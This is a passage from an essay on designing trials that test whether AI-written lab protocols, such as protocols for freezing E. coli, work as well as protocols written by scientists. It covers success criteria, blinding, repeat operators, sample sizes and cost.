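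The organisers also need to define success before the first run. For frozen *E. coli*, they might require that at least half the cells survive a month in the freezer. Hong and colleagues set numerical criteria in advance but lowered one threshold after the trial ended. Nobody analysing the results yet knew which group was which, so the change couldn't have been chosen to favour either group.

At least two operators should run each protocol, on different days, to show whether a result depends on one person or one batch of reagents. But repeating the same protocol does not replace testing more protocols. If 90% of the scientists' protocols worked and only 50% of a model's did, a trial would need about 20 protocols from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 70% of the model's protocols worked, the trial would need about 62 from each source.

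Such a trial would be expensive, though probably less so than the novice trial, which METR (2026) says cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while the novice trial was running. Trained operators could test routine protocols in days or weeks rather than months, and cheaper checks could first remove protocols with obvious faults. The organisers should still run a random sample of the rejected protocols to estimate how many were sound.
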